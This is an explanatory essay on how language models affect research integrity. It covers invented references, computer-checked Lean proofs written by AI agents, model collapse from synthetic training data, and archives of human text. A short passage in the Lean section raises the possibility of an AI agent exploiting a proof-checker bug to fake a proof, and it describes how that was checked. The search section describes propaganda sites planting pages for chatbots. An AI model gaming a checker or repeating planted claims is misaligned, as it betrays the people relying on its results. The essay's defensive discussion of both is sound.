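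Errors already in print are harder to deal with. Retraction Watch, a news site about scientific misconduct and error, created a database of retracted papers that is now free to use, so reference software can warn authors who try to cite one. The database can only help after a journal acts. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the 2,810 papers his team flagged remain uncorrected, so journals have dealt with only about 45. Retraction would be too harsh for a paper with a sound experiment and one invented reference in its introduction, but a short correction would tell readers that the reference is invented. Topaz's team wants integrity databases to record invented references as a separate category, and publishers to check references before peer review.

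### Clearer English

Most leading journals publish in English, so researchers who write it as a second language have to spend more time on each paper or pay for editing. Models save much of that time and money. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025, 72 per cent of biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers showed signs of model use, compared with 37 per cent from English-speaking countries. South Korea had the highest share, at 85 per cent, and the United Kingdom the lowest, at 28 per cent.

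The gains in output follow a similar pattern. In the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43 per cent on arXiv and 89 per cent on bioRxiv after they began using models. Researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries increased theirs by 24 per cent on arXiv. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the difference is what one would expect if models mainly help people who write slowly in English.

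Rules against machine text can therefore do the most harm to people who use it for a good reason. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that once good prose is no longer a sign of good research, editors may pay more attention to an author's reputation and institution, which would reverse some of the gains made by researchers outside the famous universities.

### Models that find errors

Models can also check papers. In *To err is human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a model to look for objective mistakes in published AI research, such as wrong formulas and tables that contradict the text. Human experts reviewed 316 of the suspected mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. At that rate, about five of every six warnings an author receives would be correct, and catching those mistakes before publication is well worth the effort of dismissing the sixth.

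The average number of suspected mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Authors may have become less careful, but papers may also have become longer or more mathematical, and most of the mistakes were minor. The increase can't all be due to language models, because hardly anyone wrote papers with them in 2021 or 2022. Comparing papers of similar length with and without signs of model use would be a better test of their effect.

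A model can find these mistakes because the evidence is in the paper itself. It can't tell from the text whether a laboratory measured what it says it measured, or whether the authors left out a failed experiment. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check a complete proof line by line.

### More papers for the same number of checks

A larger scientific record is harder to use even if the average paper stays as reliable as before, because a smaller share of papers gets checked. Suppose that 10 per cent of papers have a serious flaw and that other teams can try to replicate 1,000 papers a year. If output doubles from 100,000 papers a year to 200,000, the number of flawed papers rises from 10,000 to 20,000, and the share that anyone tries to replicate falls from 1 per cent to half a per cent.

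Retraction and replication figures can't yet show whether the average paper has become less reliable, because journals often take years to retract a paper and most teams never repeat one another's experiments. The best available evidence is mixed. According to Emi, reviewers at ICLR 2026 gave lower scores to submissions with more machine text, but reviewers can reject weak submissions before they are published. A better test would be to try to replicate random samples of recent papers with and without signs of model use.

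## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so mathematicians don't have to rely on reviewers or know who wrote it. In 2026, teams of AI agents produced such proofs running to tens of millions of lines, far more than anyone could read. People still have to check that a proof establishes the statement they care about. The approach also works for some software, but most claims about the world depend on observations that no program can check.

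### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. One of them, Lean, is also a programming language. This is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl
```

overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* explains the layout. The theorem's name comes first, its statement follows the colon, and its proof follows `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, the rule that everything equals itself. An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` as a placeholder.

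Longer proofs use commands that calculate or search for the next step. Lean expands these into a full proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules. If a command has a bug, or a model has written nonsense, the kernel should reject the result. Users therefore have to trust the kernel but not the author.

Human reviewers are slower than computers and can miss gaps. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, several mathematicians worked on the proof for two months before one asked a question that exposed a critical gap, and Wiles needed a year to repair it.

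With a formal proof, Hardwig's layperson, B, no longer needs evidence about the expert, A, because B can download the proof and check it by computer. B still depends on the people who wrote the kernel, the program that checks the proof, but the same kernel checks every theorem, so many users have reason to look for its faults.

### Mathlib as a registry of results

Lean users share a library called Mathlib, which works as a registry of established results. Each entry has a name, an exact statement and a proof that Lean's kernel has accepted. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that anyone can use a result without understanding its proof, because Lean checks that they apply it correctly. People review each addition to see whether its definitions are right and whether others can build on it.

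That review is slow. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Mathlib has around 3,000 open proposals for additions or changes, more than 600 of them active in the review queue. Its maintainers don't accept reviews by AI and are reluctant to review AI-written code, most of which is poor.

A correct proof can still be a bad addition to a shared body of proofs. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe a team that was formalising a sphere-packing result when a company used AI to produce its own version. Although the team also used AI, it found cleaning up the company's code more trouble than starting again.

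*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes an attempt by Axiom Math, an AI company, to build a reusable library with AI. The company converted the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, from about 7,500 pages into 16 million lines of Lean. Permanent tags link every formal definition and theorem to the original text, so a reader who doubts one can compare the two versions. But the library has about 2,100 lines for each page of the original, so people are unlikely to compare more than a small part of it.

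### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib. People suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. Before agents tried to prove an intermediate statement, others usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false statements early.

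At first the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared map of which theorems depend on which. The Next Web calculates that the text they generated would cost about $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed that it was valid. He has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a more modern proof. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he wrote that he had already been 99.9 per cent sure of the theorem, so the work added essentially nothing to mathematics. He was impressed that AI could formalise thousands of pages of literature so quickly.

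The classification of finite simple groups was a harder test of the published record. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube onto itself, and the classification lists the building blocks of every finite group. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days in October to produce a formal proof of 43.1 million lines.

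Most of the problems they found in the published work were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more notable. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) describes the worst, a 1986 proof that depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way. Experts had relied for 40 years on a correct result with a faulty proof, even though the result supported one of the most famous theorems in mathematics.

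Formal proof is most useful for new results, which mathematicians have no reason to believe yet. In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians rushed to check it with a program he had just created. Checking an ordinary proof of that importance could have taken years.

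### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another has to give a natural number, so Lean treats 2 − 3 as 0. Division by zero also has to return a value, which by convention is 0. These conventions don't cause contradictions, because the rules that would fail for zero exclude it, but they can make a careless statement provable.

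Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a bank account can never be overdrawn. They state in Lean that for any balance *b* and withdrawal *w*, both natural numbers, *b* − *w* is at least 0. Lean accepts a one-line proof, because its subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. But a customer with 2 pounds could then withdraw 3 and have a balance of 0, so the bank would lose a pound. If the programmer used integers, which include negative numbers, 2 − 3 would be −1 and the statement would be false. To prove something useful, the programmer would have to show that the software refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance.

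Division can cause the same kind of mistake. "Every number is 1 divided by some number" is false in ordinary arithmetic, because 1 divided by a number is never 0. Lean defines 1 / 0 as 0, so the statement can be proved there.

*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a fake proof of the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal version requires the sum of two primes minus the even number to be 0, rather than requiring the sum to equal the even number. Negative results count as 0, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upwards. For 20, for example, 6 − 20 counts as 0. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement was true even though it was not the Goldbach conjecture.

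A misleading definition can be hard to spot because it may be far from the theorem. In an online discussion, a member of the Lean community posted a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with an extra line that made every power equal 1 (Lean community, 2023). The theorem looked normal, but it stated only that 1 + 1 does not equal 1.

When a computer checks a proof, people still have to check the statement and its definitions, which can be far shorter than the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this takes very little work because the statement is one line long and a program confirmed that it matches Mathlib's version. The classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). An expert who could check 50 lines an hour would need about three weeks to read those definitions and more than 400 years to read the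 whole proof.

Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated of those definitions. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This argument doesn't cover a definition that accidentally let in too many groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

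Readers also need to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a similar audit of 26 Lean files behind the website's pages. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

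Even if the formal statement is right, the argument in the paper may be wrong. OpenAI published both a written and a Lean proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" in finite time. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also argue that no computer program can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. An expert can still check a particular statement. Avigad and colleagues wrote that there seemed to be little doubt about the result, though they found most of the written proof incomprehensible.

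### Added axioms and kernel bugs

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and authors can add their own. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) openly used an axiom from which any statement follows, to state the classification of finite simple groups without proving it. A finished proof that relied on such an axiom would be worthless. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem it lists only the three standard ones.

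A bug in the kernel is harder to guard against. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's official kernel accepted it because of a missing check. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that an independent kernel, nanoda, accepted it too, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed a week before the official kernel's bug was reported. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

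In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent kernels are worth the computing resources they need. He knows of no case where one caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura replies that an invalid proof needed two different bugs to get past both the official Lean kernel and nanoda, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. This protection depends on the kernels having different bugs. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developers had copied that part of the design.

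Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. If ordinary set theory is free of contradictions, con-leche's checking method can't accept a proof of a contradiction. Bugs in the software that runs con-leche could still cause mistakes, so another kernel uses a translation into a different programming language.

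Software around the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean mark a nonsense proof as checked.

An AI agent under pressure to finish might exploit a bug in Lean instead of proving the theorem. Buzzard checked Anthropic's code for this by having another agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It flagged about 100, and he saw nothing suspicious in them. Breitner has not seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to. So far, statements that don't match the advertised claim have been a much more common problem than false proofs.

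### Checking content outside mathematics

Software is the field closest to mathematics, because a program is also a formal text. A developer can write a precise statement of what a program should do, called a specification, and prove that the code meets it. According to slides from Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that, within a size limit, decompressing a compressed file returns the original.

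That theorem doesn't cover malicious files. A programmer writing on kirancodes.me tested lean-zip, a compression library verified in Lean, and found that it used the size written in an archive without checking it. The programmer also found a memory bug that a 156-byte file could trigger in Lean's runtime, the software that runs finished Lean programs. Neither bug contradicted a proof. The programmer concluded, as quoted on Hacker News, that the first was "a missing specification" and the second was in software that the proofs assumed was correct.

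Some data analysis can be nearly as open to checking. If researchers publish their data and code, anyone can run the analysis and see whether it produces the reported numbers. This catches mistakes and invented results, whether a person or a model wrote the paper. It can't show that the data are genuine or that the researchers reported all their tests. In the earlier example of 1,000 possible links between nutrients and diseases, rerunning the analysis would reproduce all 50 chance findings.

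Comparing a claim with its cited source, as Wikipedia's rules require, is a looser check of the same kind. A person or a model has to interpret both texts, and may misread them, because there is no kernel to do the comparison.

Checking the content works best when the claim is precise and the reader has everything needed to test it. Developers, publishers and editors can often arrange this by asking for a working demonstration of a security flaw, the code behind a graph or the page number of a quotation. This also moves some of the work from the reviewer to the author.

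Computer-checked proofs help much less with news, history and most experiments. A reader can't rerun a private meeting between two ministers, and repeating an experiment may cost as much as doing it the first time. Historians can compare surviving letters, but they have to judge whether the writers were honest and well placed to know. A proof can show that a conclusion follows from what witnesses reported, but not that the reports are true. For claims like these, people still need to know who observed what, and when they recorded it.

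## Archives of human text and the problem of training on machine text

A dated record from the time is often the best evidence for a claim that depends on what somebody observed. If the record is from before late 2022, a person probably wrote it. Several people have proposed preserving such text in verified human archives, mainly because they fear that language models will deteriorate if they learn from machine-generated text. Research since 2024 has weakened that argument, and developers now deliberately train models on trillions of tokens of generated text. The archives are still worth keeping because people can use them to check what a source said before anyone could easily generate a convincing substitute.

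### How repeated copying loses variety

Model collapse is easiest to see in a model with only two numbers. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A researcher fits a model by measuring 100 people and calculating the average and the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The researcher then discards the measurements, draws 100 new heights from the fitted curve, fits a second curve to those, and repeats the process.

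The simplest estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own average. A sample is always a little closer to its own average than to the true one, so this estimate comes out too low. As Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, note, its expected value is (n − 1)/n of the true variance for a sample of size n. With 100 people the factor is 0.99, and it applies again in every round:

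expected variance after t rounds = 0.99^t × original variance

After 100 rounds the expected variance is 37 per cent of the original, or a standard deviation of about 6 cm. If the average stayed at 170 cm, the share of people over two metres tall would fall from one in 740 to about one in three million. The average also drifts, typically by about 8 cm over the 100 rounds, because each round adds a small sampling error that nothing corrects.

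Statisticians often divide by 99 instead of 100 to remove the bias. This keeps the expected variance at its original level, but only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. In a typical run, the variance still falls to about 36 per cent of its original level after 100 rounds, compared with 13 per cent without the correction. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance eventually shrinks to zero even with the correction. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) gives a similar proof for any fixed sample size of three or more.

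Rare facts can disappear from text in much the same way. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues imagine that 1 per cent of people wear red hats and everyone else wears blue ones. A random sample of 20 people has an 82 per cent chance of containing no red hats. A model trained on that sample would write only about blue hats, and once its output was online, red hats would be even rarer in the next sample.

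### What happens if the old data stay

Shumailov and colleagues also tested language models, in an experiment that made model collapse famous. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for several generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, and the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits. Later models mostly produced more predictable text, but they also made errors that the first would never have made.

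The models degraded only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in each round. Even without that text, the models remained usable by some measures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in an earlier version of the experiment, prediction error rose, fell back and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's.

The main objection to the experiment is that developers don't throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, error rose with every generation. When they added the output to everything they already had, error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tested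 whether models preserve their starting data, whoever wrote it.)

They also explained the difference with a simple linear model. If new data replace old data, each generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the tenth batch makes up a tenth of the pool, and its sampling noise adds only a hundredth as much squared error as the first batch's. The total is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... times the first generation's error, and this sum stays below 1.65.

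The same change almost eliminates collapse in the example of people's heights. Turgeman and Tirer's results imply the following:

| What each new curve learns from | Expected variance, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Only the 100 heights from the previous curve | 37% after 100 rounds |
| All heights so far, with only generated ones added | Never below 98% |
| All heights so far, with a fixed share of real ones in each new batch | Gradually approaches 100% |

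Developers can't always tell which of their data are real. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that experiments on collapse describe how it unfolds but give no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection of text. Turgeman and Tirer's result doesn't require separating real data from generated data, because their curve treats all heights alike. But recovery is very slow when generated data make up most of each batch. In their model, if nine-tenths of each new batch is generated, halving the squared error in the average eventually takes about 32 times as much data. If less than half is generated, it takes only twice as much. Detecting generated text could therefore still save a lot of time.

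Training on synthetic data can still do harm when error is bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can do worse than one trained only on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error in image models still rose slowly when they kept all the data, and details such as glasses tended to disappear from generated faces.

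### Why the theorists disagree

Other results sound much more alarming. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that adding small, fixed proportions of real data is not enough to prevent collapse, but Turgeman and Tirer prove that any fixed proportion prevents it in their model.

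The results can all be true because they assume different things about the synthetic data. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, generated heights come from the latest curve, so they become more accurate as real measurements arrive. The pessimistic proof assumes that the synthetic data has a fixed flaw. If one document in 1,000 repeats the same error, collecting ten times as many documents brings in ten times as many copies of it. More data can't remove the error, though a small error may do little damage.

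Researchers also mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under one definition, any increase in error is collapse, while under another, error has to grow without limit. They conclude that the popular picture of useless future models depends on unrealistic assumptions, but that the loss of rare data is a real threat.

That loss matters most for shared ground truth. A model could improve on average while becoming less reliable about a small town or a rare disease, and most users would never notice. *SynthSentry* reports experiments showing that language models can remain fluent while losing facts, so users couldn't detect the loss from the quality of the prose.

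### Generated text in real training

Developers now generate training text on purpose. Usually they give a model a web page and ask it to rewrite the content more clearly or in another format. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that this method produced 2.1 trillion new tokens from 110 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2025. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, for which the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific text. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe that uses only synthetic text.

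The largest controlled comparison comes from Meta, where Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of ordinary web pages and generated text for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training only on ordinary ones.

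They also had a model write textbook chapters from keywords and outlines rather than from a full page. Models trained only on these textbooks did notably worse than those trained on web pages. A mixture with one-third textbooks eventually did better than web pages alone, but one with two-thirds did worse. The researchers consider the textbook results consistent with theories of model collapse, and found no such pattern for rewritten pages.

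The difference makes sense because a rewritten page gets its facts from the original, whereas a textbook written from keywords depends on what the generating model had already learned. Human text may therefore remain important as a source of facts even if models train mostly on rewritten versions. However, the study covered only one generation of training, so it can't show what happens when a model rewrites pages that an earlier model wrote.

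Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, later found that the format of rewritten text also matters. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models on equal amounts of original and rewritten web text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on pages rewritten as mathematical problems scored 15.3 on average, compared with 13.8 for the best collection of ordinary web pages and 13.1 for pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. Rewriting with a one-billion-parameter model worked about as well as rewriting with a 27-billion-parameter one.

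These experiments suggest that a general collapse of language models is unlikely as long as developers keep human text and choose their generated text carefully. They provide much less evidence about rare facts. A model's average score across 12 benchmarks could rise even if it lost thousands of obscure details, because the benchmarks would test hardly any of them.

### Machine text that gets through filters

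Developers have much less control over the unlabeled machine text in web crawls, where roughly a quarter of pages now contain some. They usually filter crawled pages for language and quality before training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough computing power, filtering made little difference to the resulting model. This suggests that ordinary junk does little harm, but the experiment used pages from before 2023, which probably contained very little generated text.

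*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced deliberately bad text into a training collection. The text came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from one of these mazes in 2025. FineWeb is a public training collection built from Common Crawl. The researchers searched its data from two of the affected crawls, which had captured 36 of the maze pages, and found one. That page described something as "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence.

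One page among more than 443 million documents can't do much harm, and the other 35 didn't get in. But this text was nonsense that any careful reader would reject, whereas a language model's fluent error about a census figure would look like a page that a quality filter should keep.

People can still catch some of what filters miss. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes a manual check of the most common websites in collections of western South Slavic languages. The researchers removed 1 per cent of the texts from the 2021 and 2022 crawls and 15 per cent from the 2024 crawl, and they think text generators probably caused the increase. Smaller languages also have fewer good pages to outweigh the bad ones.

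### Errors that return through search

Many chatbots search the web and summarise what they find, so a false claim can appear in their answers without being in their training data. A page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. About a sixth of the cited sources that Allaham and Diakopoulos could check were machine-generated.

Propagandists can try to exploit this by filling the web with pages for chatbots to find. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data to AI developers, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. About 33 per cent of the 450 answers repeated the false claim. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that only 5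 per cent of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8 per cent cited the network.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked only about claims it already knew the network had spread, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. Its result therefore shows how chatbots respond to such questions rather than how often ordinary users see propaganda. The audits also differ less on citations than on repeated claims, since 56 of the answers NewsGuard collected, or 12 per cent, linked to the network's pages.

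They disagree more about the cause. NewsGuard blames a deliberate campaign to influence chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots mostly cited the network on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered, and often warned that the claims were disputed. Both explanations may be partly right, because a propagandist gains most by publishing on subjects nobody else has covered. On those subjects, one well-sourced correction may help more than trying to identify every planted page.

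Repetition can also make human work harder to find, even when no one is planting text. In one part of their citation experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues had models write papers, then added these to the pool of papers that models could cite in the next round. After 11 rounds, the original 120 human papers made up 8.3 per cent of the pool and received 15.6 per cent of citations. This was nearly twice the share they would have received by random choice, but most citations still went to machine-written papers. The pool was artificial, and real search engines can favour older or better-known work.

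### Steel made before the bomb

People who argue for preserving older text often compare it to steel made before 1945. Nuclear explosions from that year onwards left traces of radioactive material in the atmosphere, and some of it ended up in new steel because steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen. The new steel could interfere with sensitive radiation detectors, so their makers turned to older steel, much of it from old ships. According to *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025), the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald suggested on December 5, 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, that future AI might similarly need data from before 2022.

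The analogy between archived human text and steel made before nuclear testing is useful but limited. Lab News' *Lab Babble*, a column prompted by the Internet Archive's trillionth saved web page, notes that the world never needed much of the old steel and that modern steelmaking produces clean metal. Radiation in the air fell after countries stopped testing nuclear bombs above ground, whereas the share of machine text online is still rising. But anyone can copy an archive without using it up, while a shipwreck yields a fixed amount of steel.

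Several large collections already exist. In 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, started lowbackgroundsteel.ai, a list of sources from before the spread of generated text. It includes a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg, and a store of computer code in an Arctic mine. The site is a catalogue, so its value depends on other organisations keeping the files.

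Old Common Crawl snapshots cover far more of the web and are free to download, but they are samples, and many pages are missing. The Internet Archive is more useful in a dispute because it keeps repeated copies of individual pages. If a ministry changes a statistic on its website and denies having published another figure, a reader can open the saved page from the previous year. Archives can also help expose a fabricated quotation attributed to a 2015 source, if that source is absent from every collection that should contain it. Absence is weaker evidence than a saved page, since archives have gaps.

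### Proving when a document existed

An archive is only useful in a dispute if both sides believe it hasn't changed. Burden and colleagues point out that a file's date is easy to alter. A cryptographic hash offers better protection. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code, typically 256 bits, and changing even one comma produces a completely different code. If the function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find a second document with the same code.

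An archivist could publish one hash for every document, but that would be unwieldy for a million of them. A Merkle tree combines them into one. With four documents, A to D, the archivist hashes each document, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes again:

```
AB   = hash(hash(A) + hash(B))
CD   = hash(hash(C) + hash(D))
root = hash(AB + CD)
```

Here `+` means writing one code after the other. The archivist publishes only the root. To prove later that B was in the collection, the archivist supplies B, the hash of A, and CD. Anyone can hash B, combine the result with the hash of A to get AB, combine that with CD, and check the answer against the published root. The two won't match if someone has altered B.

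Each extra level doubles the number of documents the tree can hold. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, documents, so proving that a document belongs to a collection of a million takes only 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes.

The root also needs a date that the archivist can't change. The archivist can print the root in a newspaper, since libraries all over the world will then hold copies. The company Surety has done this in *The New York Times* since the 1990s. The archivist can also record the root in a public blockchain, a shared ledger that is extremely expensive to rewrite. In 2017 the programmer Peter Todd used Bitcoin's blockchain to timestamp about 750 million files from the Internet Archive.

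A timestamp proves only that a document existed by a certain date, so hashing a collection in December 2026 doesn't show that its contents date from 2021. If nobody published a hash at the time, the best evidence is matching copies held by independent parties. A forger who wanted to insert a page into a 2021 Common Crawl snapshot, for example, would also have to change the copies that universities and companies downloaded that year.

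A timestamp also doesn't show that a person wrote the document, or that it is true. It doesn't reveal what else the archivist collected or left out, so someone could timestamp 1,000 different predictions about an election, publish only the one that came true, and appear to have known the result in advance.

Hash functions can also become insecure. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same code under SHA-1, once a standard function. Archivists can hash the collection again with a newer function and publish the new root before the old function becomes easy to break.

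### Who gets to use human text

Much of the human text from before 2022 is privately held. Burden and colleagues argue that companies with old emails, messages and documents have an advantage that a newcomer can't buy. Companies with many users also collect new human text and feedback on their chatbots' answers every day. Burden and colleagues worry that a few established companies could dominate AI as a result.

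European competition law offers one possible remedy. Under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a newcomer would have to show that the company holding the data is dominant and that its refusal to give access unfairly shuts out competitors. The company could try to justify its refusal by citing privacy, copyright or trade secrets. Such cases take years, and a small company that depends on investors is unlikely to wait. Germany introduced a specific rule on data access in 2021, but Burden and colleagues write that it has yet to prove effective.

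They also propose a new institution, a data trustee, to store what remains of the pre-2022 record and add any later text it can verify. Developers would pay royalties into a global fund, and some of the money would go to the main contributors. Access for non-commercial research would be cheap or free. For sensitive data, developers could use federated learning, which trains a model where the data are stored, so the developer never receives a copy.

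The success of rewritten web pages as training text weakens the economic argument for forcing companies to share data. A newcomer can download old Common Crawl snapshots and use a small model to rewrite them into useful training text. Private messages might still give established companies an advantage, but the people who wrote them never agreed to put them in a common archive. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that a central store would threaten privacy and could do great harm if someone hacked it or secretly altered its contents. Keeping several independent archives with matching hashes would reduce the danger of secret changes, but extra copies of private text would increase the threat to privacy.

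Printed books are another large source of human text, and companies are buying them in bulk. Willison (2026) describes how 404 Media hid a tracking device in one large order and traced it to an Amazon site in Las Vegas that destroys books as it scans them. Destroying a copy loses little if libraries hold others. But the only convenient version of a rare book might end up in a company's private files, where no reader could use it to check a claim.

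### What old text can't provide

An archive that stops in 2022 can't be used to check who won an election in 2024, whether a medicine approved in 2025 is safe, or how a programming tool released last month works. To answer questions like these, archivists have to keep saving new pages, including machine-generated ones, and record where and when they found them.

Publishers are making it harder to archive web pages. In August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive from saving anything except Reddit's home page, because AI companies were taking Reddit's posts from the archive. *The New York Times* has also blocked the archive's crawler. Publishers can reasonably object if companies use an archive to avoid paying for a licence, but blocking it also prevents it from keeping an independent record of changes to their articles. They could instead let the archive save pages immediately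 and delay public access, or allow people to view single pages but not download millions.

Copyright also limits access to text that archivists have already saved. In the United States, books published before 1931 are free for anyone to copy, but most later ones are not. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Internet Archive could not lend scans of copyrighted books without permission, and publishers had more than 500,000 titles removed from lending. Researchers have assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, so a large legal collection is possible, but it would still leave out most of the books and journalism of the past century.

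Archives also hold much less human text in some languages than in others. For a language such as Greenlandic, scanning local newspapers or recording fluent speakers would probably add more to shared ground truth than saving another billion English pages.

A date before ChatGPT doesn't guarantee a human author, either. Bots had already written nearly all of the Cebuano Wikipedia, and many websites used automatic translation. After correcting for false alarms, Visokay and colleagues estimated that between 0.8 and 4.9 per cent of pages in 2019 contained machine text, depending on how central the site was. Some of that may be detector error that the correction missed. Careful archivists would therefore record what they know about how each collection was produced, as well as its date.

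Text written since 2022 is harder to certify as human. A novelist who starts a book today without a model can timestamp every draft, but the timestamps would look the same if a model had written the drafts. Adding new human writing to an archive therefore requires evidence about the author.

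## Labels for machine text and registries of human authors

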